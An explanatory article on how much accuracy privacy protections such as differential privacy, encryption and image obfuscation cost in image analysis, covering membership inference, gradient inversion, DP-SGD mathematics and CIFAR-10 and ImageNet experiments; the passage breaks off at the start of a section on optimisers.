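# How much accuracy privacy protection costs in image analysis

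## What privacy protection and accuracy mean for image analysis

Image analysis is the use of software to get information out of pictures, such as naming the disease in a scan, finding the pedestrians in a street scene or tracing the edge of a tumour. Most of this software now consists of models, which are programs that learn a task from thousands or millions of example images. Many of those examples, and many of the pictures users later submit for analysis, show people. Privacy protection here means limiting what someone else can learn about those people. Engineers do this by altering the images, adding random noise while the model learns, or computing on data that stays encrypted. Any of these methods can reduce accuracy or require more computing time or money, by amounts that vary widely between methods and tasks.

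### What an X-ray and a street photograph can give away

The shape of the ribs and lungs in a chest X-ray can identify a patient even after the hospital removes the name. Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature*, trained a network to judge whether two chest X-rays came from the same person, using a public collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. Given a random matching pair and a random mismatched pair, the network ranked the matching pair higher 99.4% of the time. One version still caught 86% of matching pairs with scans twelve years apart. Someone who has a single named X-ray can therefore search a supposedly anonymous dataset for the same patient, then read the diagnosis and treatment history filed with the matching image.

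An X-ray also contains information that radiologists do not expect. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays. The models scored 91% to 99% on the same ranking measure, where 50% is guessing. Noise in the images lowered the score to 74–80% and blurring lowered it to 64–72%, both still better than guessing.

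An attacker may also try to find out whether the X-ray helped to train a model, which is called membership inference. Models are often slightly more confident about images they were trained on, so an attacker who already has the patient's X-ray can submit it and check how confident the answer is. This may be harmless if the training set covered the general population, but Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, point out that membership in a cancer-only training set reveals that the person has cancer. They trained 200 models on each of seven medical datasets and measured the attack's success for each patient. The attack succeeded almost every time for a few patients, even where the average over all records was close to guessing.

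Different privacy risks can need different protections. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) found that how strongly a chest X-ray model encoded a patient's sex, race or age barely predicted that patient's exposure to membership inference. When they erased most of the demographic information, the membership attack worked as well as before.

In a street photograph, faces and licence plates identify people directly, and the background can reveal much else about them. Jin, Li and Sun (2026), in *VeilLens*, gave street images to a commercial model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which placed 40.2% of them within half a kilometre of the true location. In one of their examples, the clue is an arched stone gate that matches the Sterntor in Bonn. In another, a shared picnic suggests that two people are close. A year earlier, Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing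 the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, tested 25 models and found them poor at locating generic street views, but 61% accurate on pictures resembling social media posts. The two studies used different images and models, so comparing their results doesn't cleanly measure progress, but plain street scenes look less safe than they did in 2025. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) also cites work in which models inferred socioeconomic status and lifestyle from seemingly innocuous pictures.

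The photograph may also be in a model's training set. Researchers have recovered recognisable training pictures from trained models, including image generators, according to *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024). CDEI, a UK government centre, published it in a series with NIST, the US standards institute.

### Where protection acts, and against whom

Calling something private means little without a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they can see and what they want to learn. Jin and colleagues assume a non-expert stranger who has the shared photograph, search engines, public maps and off-the-shelf AI models. They exclude the platform that hosts the picture, anyone with private knowledge of the victim, and professional investigators. Knolle and colleagues assume an ordinary user who sees only a model's predictions. A measure that stops one of these attackers may not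 stop the other.

| Where it acts | Measures | Protects against | Leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image | Obfuscation, generative replacement, defacing | Anyone who receives the altered copy | Whatever the alteration missed; the original file |
| Training | Differential privacy (DP) | Anyone who uses or inspects the finished model | Stored images; images that users submit later |
| Computation | Homomorphic encryption (HE), secure multiparty computation (MPC) | The server or partner that does the computing | The result, including a trained model once in use |

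Obfuscation means blurring, pixelating or otherwise degrading private content. Generative replacement puts a synthetic face or body in place of a real one, and defacing removes or alters facial features in a head scan. With all of these methods, nobody needs to trust the recipient of the image. But they leave the rest of the picture unchanged, and background details, such as a gate behind a blurred face, can reveal where a photograph was taken. Jin and colleagues used a generative editor to paint over such details, which cut the share of images that an attack could locate within half a kilometre from 40.2% to 14.6%.

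DP is applied during training. In DP-SGD, its standard form for neural networks, the training software limits how much any one example can influence the model and adds random noise. This protects people in the training set from anyone who later obtains the model, but not from a thief who copies the image archive. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* lists stored data among the things DP does not necessarily protect. Developers often train a model on public images first and apply DP only when adapting it to private ones. That usually improves accuracy, but the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), from the same UK–US series, cautions that the public images get no protection.

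Homomorphic encryption (HE) allows a computer to calculate on data without decrypting it, and secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. A hospital can use them when it does not trust the cloud service that runs the analysis. But Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, note that a model's predictions can still reveal what it learned, even if its training was encrypted. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) distinguishes input privacy, which hides what goes into a computation, from output privacy, which limits what the result reveals. Cryptography provides input privacy and differential privacy (DP) provides output privacy, so a system that needs both must use both methods and accept the drawbacks of each.

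### Why federated learning is not enough

In federated learning, several hospitals train one model together. Each trains on its own images and sends model updates, in effect lists of numbers, to a central server that merges them. The images never leave the hospital, but the method gives no formal privacy guarantee because the updates depend on the images and can reveal much of their content.

Researchers disagree about how much model updates reveal about training images in practice. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, recovered nearly complete batches of training images from a single round of updates by only observing an honestly run system. Their method needs a network whose first layer connects every pixel to every unit, which the usual convolutional image networks do not have. Valadi, Beerens and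 colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, attacked modern classifiers and three object detectors. They assumed an "honest-but-curious" server, one that follows the rules but tries to learn what it can from the updates, and judged reconstruction improbable in modern configurations. However, one detector became vulnerable when the sites ran it in inference mode while training. The study covers only attacks that search for an image matching the update, so it does not rule out the more direct algebraic approach of Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi.

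Both results can be right, since they concern different networks and different attacks. But a hospital knows only which attacks have worked so far and has no upper limit on the risk. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers jointly trained models to predict readmission after heart failure, using tables of patient data rather than images. The Swedish privacy regulator concluded that the shared model weights might expose patient information, and the project was not extended. Even perfect secrecy during training would not remove the risk, because membership inference targets the finished model, which federated learning does not protect.

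### Differential privacy in one line

DP does supply a ceiling. Let M be a randomised procedure such as training a model, let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in one record, and let S be any set of possible outcomes. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

This inequality means that including or leaving out one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. ε and δ make up the privacy budget, and smaller values mean stronger protection. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025), in *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*, stress that the guarantee is a property of the procedure, not the dataset, and that it holds whatever else the attacker knows.

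Because ε appears in an exponent, its size is easy to misjudge. Suppose an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular X-ray was in the training set. The table shows the highest confidence the attacker could reach from the finished model if the X-ray was in the set, ignoring δ.

| ε | e^ε | Highest justified confidence, from an even bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 1.3 | 57% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
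| 3 | 20 | 95% |
| 8 | about 3,000 | 99.97% |

Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal also express the guarantee as a limit on an attacker's error rates. At ε = 1, an attacker who wrongly labels 1% of non-members as members can correctly identify at most about 2.7% of members. At ε = 8, the limit rises to nearly all members, so the formal guarantee is very weak. These are worst-case limits, and real attackers may fall far short of them.

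The allowance δ is roughly the probability that the privacy loss exceeds ε. Researchers usually set δ near one divided by the number of records. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues set it to about six in a million for 153,502 training X-rays.

The strength of a privacy guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. The full X-ray collection holds 193,311 images from 45,016 patients, more than four per patient on average, but its stated guarantee covers single images, not whole patients. Patients with several records can therefore face more risk than the guarantee implies. In tests by Knolle and colleagues at ε = 1, attack success for some of these patients exceeded the limit implied by the per-record guarantee.

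### Scoring the task

Utility is how well a model does its task once the protection is in place, and the score depends on the task.

- Accuracy is the share of answers that are right.
- AUROC, the ranking measure used above, is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.
- Average precision (AP), the usual score for object detection, combines how many of the objects a model finds with how many of its detections are correct.
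- The Dice score measures the overlap between a predicted region, such as a tumour outline, and the true one, from 0 to 1.
- The Matthews correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely yes-or-no predictions track the truth, counting all four kinds of right and wrong answer.

Accuracy alone can make a useless model look good. If one scan in a hundred shows a tumour, a program that always answers "healthy" is 99% accurate, but its AUROC is 50%, the same as random guessing.

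Equal drops in accuracy can also increase errors by very different proportions. A fall from 99% to 98% and a fall from 70% to 69% are both losses of one percentage point, or 100 more mistakes per 10,000 images. But the first model's errors doubled from 100 to 200, while the second's rose only from 3,000 to 3,100.

The chest X-ray model of Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues reached an AUROC of 89.71% without DP and 87.36% with DP at ε = 7.89. The loss is 2.35 points, and the paper describes the private model as reaching 97% of the score without DP. Since random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, it is fairer to compare how far each model scored above 50%. By that measure, the private model kept 94% of the non-private model's performance.

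Any such figure comes from comparing results on the same task and test images with and without protection, using the unprotected result as the baseline. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained the same compact network with and without DP, chose training settings separately for each version, and tested both on the same 39,809 X-rays. The 2.35-point loss they found is therefore the effect of DP on that network. It doesn't include any further advantage a larger unprotected model might have had.

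Privacy has to be measured separately from accuracy, because a less accurate model is not always more private. Askari and Golnari compared two small classifiers built on the same pretrained chest X-ray model. The simpler one had a diagnostic AUROC of 77.2% and the more complex one 76.6%, but the membership attack scored 69.4% against the simpler and 90.7% against the more complex. Choosing the simpler design reduced the leak without lowering accuracy, but gave no formal privacy guarantee.

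Average accuracy doesn't capture every effect of privacy protection. Encrypted analysis can give nearly the same answers as ordinary analysis but take far longer, which means more waiting and higher computing bills for the hospital. Accuracy may also fall more for some people than for others. Gary Howarth, a scientist at NIST, says that small groups tend to stand out in data and may need more noise to protect them. In the X-ray study, though, the drop for each diagnosis had almost no correlation with its number of examples (0.06). The diagnoses that were already hard for the unprotected model tended to lose most. The drop was 3.82 points for congestion and 1.55 for fluid around the right lung.

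## What mathematics says about the accuracy that noise must cost

DP-SGD limits each image's influence and adds noise, and both can lower accuracy. The arithmetic of a single training step shows how large the noise is and what reduces it. Other mathematical results show that some loss is unavoidable in certain situations.

### One step of private training

A neural network contains millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In ordinary training, the software takes a batch of images and computes a gradient for each one. The gradient has one number per parameter, which describes how the error on that image changes as that parameter changes. The software averages the gradients and moves the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

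Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, set out the private version that most later work uses. For a batch of B images, the software does the following at each step:

1. Compute the gradient of each image separately.
2. Clip each gradient: if it is longer than a limit C, shrink it to length C.
3. Add the clipped gradients together.
4. Add random noise to every number in the sum, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σC.
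5. Divide by B and update the parameters.

In symbols, with $g_i$ for the gradient of image i, w for the parameters and η for the step size:

$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\right),\qquad w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\tilde g .$$

After clipping, adding or removing one image changes the sum by at most C, so noise proportional to C can hide any single image. The noise multiplier σ sets that proportion. Published formulas differ on when to add the noise. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, a review by Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2026), gives a formula that adds it after dividing by B. Taken literally, this would make the noise B times larger than in the standard method.

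Suppose a network has 4.9 million parameters, with C = 1 and σ = 1. Each parameter receives its own noise, of typical size 1/B after the division. The length of the whole noise vector is that size times the square root of the number of parameters:

$$\frac{\sigma C\sqrt{d}}{B}=\frac{\sqrt{4{,}900{,}000}}{128}\approx 17 .$$

The signal is the average of the clipped gradients, and its length is at most 1. It is usually shorter because gradients from different images partly cancel. With a batch of 4,096 images, the noise length falls to about 0.54.

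A network can still learn when the noise is 17 times as long as the signal, because the noise points in a new random direction at every step and much of it cancels out. The signal accumulates if it keeps pointing roughly the same way. After T steps, a steady signal has grown T-fold and the noise only √T-fold. In the example with 128 images, a perfectly steady signal of length 1 would match the accumulated noise after about 300 steps. Real signals are weaker and change direction as the network learns, so they take longer.

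A low clipping limit C shrinks many gradients, and Abadi and colleagues warn that their average may then point in a very different direction from the true average. A high limit preserves the direction but requires more noise. They suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients.

### How the budget accumulates

Each step reveals a little about the images in its batch, so the privacy budget has to cover all the steps together. The simplest rule adds up the ε of every step. That overstates the cost, because the privacy loss at each step is itself random and the losses partly offset one another. Abadi and colleagues devised a way of tracking the distribution of these losses, the moments accountant, and proved that a given (ε, δ) is achievable with

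$$\sigma\;\ge\; c\,\frac{q\sqrt{T\log(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon},$$

where T is the number of steps, c is a constant and q = B/N is the chance that a given image out of N lands in a given batch. The formula holds only when ε is small relative to q²T.

For fixed noise, ε grows with the square root of the number of steps. In the paper's example, each batch holds 1% of the data and σ is 4. The privacy budget ε is 1.26 after 100 passes through the data and 2.55 after 400, so quadrupling the training about doubles the budget. The best earlier accounting method gave 9.34 and 24.22 for the same two runs. The model and its noise were identical, so the better mathematics improved the guarantee without reducing accuracy.

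The budget also limits how much developers can experiment, because each training setting they try on the private images uses some of it. Mohammadi and colleagues point out, however, that once training ends, users can query the model any number of times without using more of the budget.

### Data, parameters and batch size

These formulas can be combined into a rough guide to what makes private training easier. With a steady signal, the ratio of accumulated signal to accumulated noise after T steps is √T·B/(σ√d), where d is the number of parameters. Substituting the smallest σ that the formula of Abadi and colleagues allows gives

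$$\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}}\;\propto\;\frac{N\varepsilon}{\sqrt{d}} .$$

Doubling the number of training images therefore helps as much as doubling ε, without weakening the privacy guarantee. This is the main reason to expect a smaller loss of accuracy with a national archive of scans than with one clinic's collection. A network with 100 times as many parameters would need ten times as many images to keep the same ratio.

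Developers can reduce d by training only part of a network. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, Abadi and colleagues took the early layers from a network trained on other photographs that they treated as public, and trained only the final layers privately. But extra parameters do less harm than the square-root rule implies. When Abadi and colleagues enlarged a network for reading handwritten digits, its accuracy did not fall. They suggest that larger networks may tolerate noise better.

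Batch size drops out of the ratio because its benefit and its drawback cancel. Increasing the batch from 128 to 4,096 images makes the noise in the average 32 times smaller, but it also makes each image 32 times more likely to be in any given batch. With the 153,502 X-rays that Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used for training, that chance rises from 0.08% to 2.7%. Each step therefore uses about 32 times as much of the privacy budget. Over a fixed number of epochs there are 32 times fewer steps, and the total ε rises by a factor of √32, or about 5.7. A developer who raises σ by the same factor to compensate still has 5.7 times less noise in the average at each step, but has fewer steps in which to learn.

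In practice, large batches still often give better accuracy. Training a neural network is unstable, and it may not recover from a run of very noisy steps. The cancellation also breaks down when σ is small, because the budget then grows much faster than it does in the formula, so a developer with small batches can't simply lower σ. But a batch can also be too large, because very large batches leave few updates. Abadi and colleagues got their best results on the digits with batches of roughly √N images, about 245 out of 60,000.

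### A minimum amount of noise

How small σ can be is the subject of Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*. They consider one epoch of M updates, in which the software shuffles the images and uses each of them once. Their attacker attempts membership inference and can make two kinds of error: a false alarm or a miss. With random guessing, the two error rates add up to 1. The authors measure the attacker's advantage by the separation κ, the greatest distance between the error rates an attacker can achieve and those of random guessing. It runs from 0 for guessing to about 0.71 for an attacker who is never wrong. They prove that at least one of these must hold:

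$$\sigma\ge\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\ln M}}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \kappa\ge\frac{1}{2\sqrt2}-\frac{1}{4\sqrt{2\pi\ln M}}.$$

For M = 1,000, either σ is at least 0.27 or the separation is at least 0.32. A separation of 0.32 means the attacker's two error rates can add up to as little as 0.55. If half the images the attacker examines were in the training set, the attacker would judge about 72% of all the images correctly.

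In the proof, the attacker knows the batch size and the sum of all the other clipped gradients, and subtracts that sum from each published update. The M remainders contain only noise, except that one also contains the image's gradient if the image was in the training set. A gradient at the clipping limit has length 1/σ in units of the noise's standard deviation. The attacker looks at the largest remainder. Pure noise rarely produces a value much above √(2 ln M), which is about 3.7 for 1,000 updates, so a gradient longer than that tends to stand out.

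With more updates, more noise hides the image, but the benefit grows extremely slowly. With batches of 256, the required σ is about 0.24 for ImageNet, which has 1.3 million photographs, and still 0.17 for a collection of 5.8 billion. A similar result holds if the software draws each batch independently at random, as most privacy accounting assumes, but the floor on the separation is about 37% lower because some images are never drawn.

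Ertan and van Dijk then trained networks with the noise set exactly at the threshold. The table shows their results for CIFAR-10 after 25 epochs, with the lowest ε that an independent accounting method allows for each run.

| Batch size | σ | Accuracy without noise or clipping | Accuracy with both | Loss in points | ε is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.29 | 82.2% | 43.4% | 38.8 | 219 |
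| 512 | 0.33 | 79.5% | 61.9% | 17.6 | 176 |
| 1,024 | 0.36 | 77.9% | 67.0% | 10.9 | 153 |
| 4,096 | 0.45 | 54.5% | 48.3% | 6.2 | 107 |

Larger batches lose less accuracy, as the noise calculation predicts. But the loss at a batch size of 4,096 is small partly because even the unprotected baseline learned badly with so few updates.

The last column shows that ε at the threshold is above 100, which makes the formal guarantee worthless. The theorem identifies an amount of noise below which privacy is certainly limited, but useful guarantees need far more. Abadi and colleagues used σ between 2 and 8. The theorem alone does not rule out strong privacy below the threshold, because a separation of 0.32 is compatible with an ε of about 1. The separate accounting shows that the actual ε is much higher.

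Private training can also achieve higher accuracy than these figures show. Ertan and van Dijk chose the learning settings for training without noise and kept them when they added it, adjusting only the clipping limit. They state that they were not aiming for peak accuracy. A decade earlier, Abadi and colleagues had reached 73% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, a far stronger guarantee, using large batches, more noise and early layers trained on public images. The 39-point loss in the first row is therefore mostly evidence that small batches and settings chosen for noiseless training work poorly when noise is added.

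Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limit to the attacker that the definition of DP assumes, rather than to DP-SGD. That attacker sees every update and knows the combined gradient of everyone else's images, which few real attackers would. Someone who obtains only the finished model has much less information. Assuming a less informed attacker might allow less noise, but the guarantee would then fail against anyone who knew more than assumed. The proof covers a single epoch, and Ertan and van Dijk leave extending it to longer training as an open problem.

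### Why rare images may lose most

Some of the loss may come from the images themselves, whatever the training method. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) observes that a class such as "bird" contains many smaller kinds of image, such as different species seen close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few kinds are common and a great many are rare, a pattern called a long tail. In any training set, some kinds will appear exactly once.

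A model may be unable to work out the right label for such an image from the rest of the data, in which case it can only memorise it. This helps the model recognise later examples if the image belongs to an uncommon kind that will turn up again, but is useless if the image is a one-off. A single example isn't enough to tell these cases apart, so a model must memorise the one-offs too in order to do well on the uncommon kinds.

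Feldman defines memorisation as the difference that an image makes to the model's answer on that same image:

$$\text{mem}=\Pr[\text{correct label, trained with the image}]-\Pr[\text{correct label, trained without it}] .$$

He proves that the expected error of any learning method is at least the best achievable error plus a fixed penalty for every training example that is the only one of its kind and that the model fails to fit. The size of the penalty depends on how common the rare kinds are. In his numerical example there are 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples, and the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. A method that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible method, which would be about 15% with ten classes.

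DP limits memorisation because it restricts how far the two probabilities in the definition can differ. Suppose a model trained without a one-off image in a ten-class task would guess its label correctly 10% of the time. Ignoring δ, a model trained with the image at ε = 1 can be right at most 27% of the time, because the probability can grow by a factor of at most e¹, or about 2.7. The maximum is 74% at ε = 2 and about 96% at ε = 3. Having several similar images raises the maximum much as a larger ε does, so three of them at ε = 1 have the same maximum as one at ε = 3. The limit therefore isn't restrictive for common kinds of image, but accuracy on the rarest can fall a lot when ε is small.

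These are upper limits, and noisy training may memorise less than they permit. The argument also depends on how the data are distributed. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), later experiments on image classification supported Feldman's theory, but it is unclear how well the theory applies to more typical datasets. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorisation, notes that many memorised examples make no significant difference to any test image. Forgetting those would not reduce accuracy. But *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features, in which case forgetting them would reduce accuracy more.

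Feldman's kinds are finer than diagnoses, so his argument is compatible with the X-ray study by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, which found almost no correlation between the loss for each diagnosis and its number of examples. A rare diagnosis can have hundreds of similar training images, while a common one can include a patient whose anatomy resembles nobody else's. Comparing average scores by diagnosis would miss a loss confined to such patients.

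### Noise on each image

Developers can also add noise to every image before anyone analyses it. If the noise satisfies local differential privacy, the patient doesn't have to trust the hospital's server or the company that runs the model. Any two possible images must produce a given noisy output with probabilities that differ by a factor of at most e^ε, so the noise has to hide almost everything that distinguishes one image from another. This requirement is much stricter than in private training with DP-SGD, where the noise only has to hide one image's limited contribution to a sum.

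Even a simple average loses much more accuracy when each person adds noise than when a trusted server does. Suppose 10,000 people each have an image with a brightness between 0 and 1, and a researcher wants the mean. A trusted server can compute it and add noise once, with a standard deviation of about 0.00014 at ε = 1. If each person adds noise separately, the errors partly cancel in the average, but their standard deviation is still about 0.014, or 100 times as large. The gap grows with the square root of the number of people. When the task is to diagnose one patient from one noisy scan, there are no other people's images to average over.

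Images also contain many numbers. A standard method, the Laplace mechanism, protects a value between 0 and 1 by adding noise of scale 1/ε. If it treats every pixel separately, the pixels' privacy budgets add up. A greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, so a total budget of ε = 8 leaves about 0.00016 for each. The scale of the noise on each pixel would then be about 6,000 times the range from black to white. Shrinking or pixelating the image first leaves fewer values to protect but removes detail.

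Zheng and Hu (2025), in *Quantifying Classifier Utility under Local Differential Privacy*, offer a way to predict how often a trained classifier will survive such noise. They find how far the input can move before the classifier's answer changes, then calculate the chance that the noise stays within that distance. Their introductory example is a classifier with one input between 0 and 1, which answers "1" from 0.2 to 0.8 and "2" elsewhere. An input of 0.5 can move by 0.3 in either direction without changing the answer. Laplace noise stays within a distance θ with probability

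$$1-e^{-\theta\varepsilon},$$

which is about 45% for θ = 0.3 and ε = 2. To keep the answer with 80% probability, ε would have to be about 5.4.

For a neural network, they find the tolerated distance by testing thousands of random points around the input and widening the region until the network's answer starts to change. This requires no access to the network's internals. Developers can then compare types of noise without running each one. In the example above, a method that concentrates its output near the true value stays within the tolerated distance 86% of the time, compared with 45% for Laplace noise at the same ε.

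All d inputs must stay within the tolerated distance, so the guaranteed probability of the right answer is the single-input probability raised to the power d. For an image of 7 by 7 pixels, a single-pixel probability of 86% becomes 86% to the power 49, or about 0.06%. With Laplace noise and the same tolerance of 0.3, guaranteeing the right answer 80% of the time would take an ε of about 18 per pixel, or roughly 880 for the image, which is practically no protection.

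These are guaranteed minimums, and a classifier can do better. Noise that leaves the tested region often doesn't change the answer, and a classifier retrained on noisy images might tolerate more of it. Zheng and Hu partly address the first problem by measuring a separate tolerance for each input. Their predictions matched observed results most closely on tables of patient and customer data with noise in only two columns. Their only image test used handwritten digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, so their results don't show whether the method can predict accuracy on medical scans or street photographs.

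Mohammadi and colleagues report that adding noise during training gives better accuracy than adding it to the inputs or to the model's outputs. This noise does not, however, protect the scans that patients submit later.

### The loss on a particular dataset

A hospital cannot use any of these results to predict how many points of accuracy it will lose. The signal-to-noise ratio leaves out how difficult the task is and how much noise the network can tolerate. Feldman's penalty depends on how often each rare kind of image occurs, which nobody knows before collecting the data. These kinds also need not match any category a person would recognise. Zheng and Hu's calculation requires an already trained classifier.

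Ertan and van Dijk's experiments show how much this matters. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain the same number of training images of the same size, but CIFAR-100 divides them into 100 classes instead of ten. At a batch size of 512, the theorem gives the same threshold for both, σ = 0.33. After 25 epochs, noise and clipping had lowered accuracy by 17.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 28.6 on CIFAR-100, where it fell from 46.9% to 18.3%. On a set of 604,388 house-number photographs, with σ = 0.27, accuracy fell by only 4.2 points. The networks differed as well as the images, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the dataset. The theorem's threshold depends only on the number of updates, so no one could have predicted these losses from it.

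## Experiments with noisy training on everyday photographs

Researchers usually test private training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two sets of labelled photographs of everyday things. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, such as cats, horses and aeroplanes, and ImageNet has 1,000. Few of the pictures are sensitive, but many teams have trained ordinary models on them, which provides a well-known baseline for measuring the loss in accuracy. Differential privacy has lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points in some experiments and by more than 40 in others, depending mostly on whether the model had already been trained on other photographs without protection.

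### Training on CIFAR-10 alone

In 2016, Abadi and colleagues reached 73% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, using early layers trained on other photographs. Training from scratch, on the private images alone, is harder. In 2021, Tramèr and Boneh reached 69.3% from scratch at ε = 3. They replaced the learned early layers with fixed mathematical filters that describe each image, and trained only a simple classifier on the descriptions, which requires few noisy updates. The same design reaches only about 71% without DP, so the privacy protection lowered its accuracy by less than 2 points. However, its accuracy with DP is about 26 points below that of an ordinary deep network, which scores over 95% without DP.

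De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, showed that training methods caused much of the poor performance of ordinary deep networks under DP. Many researchers had expected these networks to do badly because the total noise grows with the number of parameters. The team took a standard 40-layer network, fixed the privacy budget at ε = 8, and made five changes one after another. The scores below are for 5,000 images held back from training.

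| Change, added in order | Accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50.8% | – |
| Group normalisation | 66.3% | 15.5 |
| Batches of 4,096 images instead of 256 | 70.0% | 3.7 |
| Weight standardisation | 71.2% | 1.2 |
| Averaging over 16 altered copies of each image | 78.4% | 7.2 |
| Parameter averaging | 79.7% | 1.3 |

Group normalisation made the largest difference. Deep networks need to keep the numbers passing between their layers within a sensible range. Most use batch normalisation, which rescales each image's numbers using the other images in the batch. DP-SGD can't use batch normalisation, because one image would then affect the gradients of all the others and clipping would no longer limit its influence. The starting network had no normalisation. Group normalisation rescales the numbers within each image separately, so it restores most of the benefit and preserves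 the privacy guarantee. Weight standardisation similarly normalises the network's parameters.

Larger batches helped by shrinking the noise in the average gradient. On a smaller, 16-layer network, accuracy kept rising up to batches of 16,384, the largest that De and colleagues tried. Training for too long lowered accuracy, because for a fixed ε, every extra step requires more noise in all the steps. With batches of 4,096, the best compromise was a noise multiplier of about 3 and roughly 2,500 steps.

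The altered copies are a variant of data augmentation, in which developers randomly crop or flip training images to make the data more varied. The usual method, which uses one altered copy per image at each step, lowered accuracy under DP. De and colleagues think the random changes made the already noisy gradients more erratic. They instead made 16 copies of each image, averaged the 16 gradients, and only then clipped the result. Each image still contributes one clipped gradient, so the extra copies use none of the privacy budget.

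Parameter averaging also cancels out some of the noise without any additional privacy loss. The privacy accounting for DP-SGD already assumes that an attacker sees the network after every step, so developers can publish a running average of those versions instead of the last one.

With still larger batches and 32 copies per image, the network reached 81.4% on the official test images at ε = 8. This is about 14 points below the same design without DP, with nearly four times as many errors. Another team soon combined these techniques with its own and reached 82.5% at the same ε. Accuracy falls quickly as the privacy guarantee gets stronger. The 40-layer network scored 73.5% at ε = 4 and 56.4% at ε = 1, while the fixed filters of Tramèr and Boneh still did better at ε = 1, with 60.3%.

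The first and last rows of the table have the same ε and almost the same network, but the first row's accuracy loss is 29 points larger because of the training method. Looking only at the first row would therefore overstate the loss due to privacy. This is a good reason to distrust large losses in studies that add DP-SGD without changing anything else.

The gains also depend on the model. In *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2025) tested the same sequence of changes on other models, using CIFAR-10 at ε = 3. For a network built on fixed filters, normalisation raised accuracy from 55.2% to 68.3%. The remaining changes together added less than a percentage point, and two of them, larger batches and parameter averaging, lowered accuracy. The number of passes through the data was fixed, so larger batches meant fewer updates.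 Classifiers built on CLIP, a model already trained on a huge collection of web images, stayed between 93.9% and 94.8% throughout.

Private training also takes far more computing. De and colleagues found that one update of a 50-layer network was about nine times slower with DP-SGD, mainly because the software must compute a separate gradient for every image. Using large batches and many copies of each image adds more computation. Their stated ε also leaves out the privacy lost by trying different settings on the same images. This omission is common in this research, but it would weaken the guarantee on real patients' scans.

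### ImageNet from scratch

The accuracy loss on ImageNet is much larger. The best earlier private model trained from scratch reached 6.9% accuracy at ε = 13.2. De and colleagues raised this to 32.4% at ε = 8, though they tried only a few settings because each run took so much computation. *Position*, a critique by Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022, later updated), reports that the record had reached 39.39% at the same ε by 2024. The best unprotected model trained only on ImageNet scores at least 86.7%, so the gap is about 47 points.

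Some of that 47-point gap arises because the private models and the 86.7% model are different networks, so none of these figures isolates the effect of the noise as the CIFAR-10 experiments do. But the gap is too large for the choice of network alone to explain. ImageNet has about 25 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, which should make private training easier. However, the model must also tell 1,000 classes apart, and the difficulty of that task evidently outweighs the benefit of the extra data.

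### A different optimiser

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the network. Developers can swap it without weakening the privacy guarantee, because it works on gradients that are already noisy. *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (Gaponov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) compares private versions of SGD, Adam and the newer Muon, which rescales each layer's update so that no single direction dominates. In theory, Muon could be expected to suit DP, because clipping mostly shortens the average gradient and changes its direction only a little, and Muon ignores the gradient's length.

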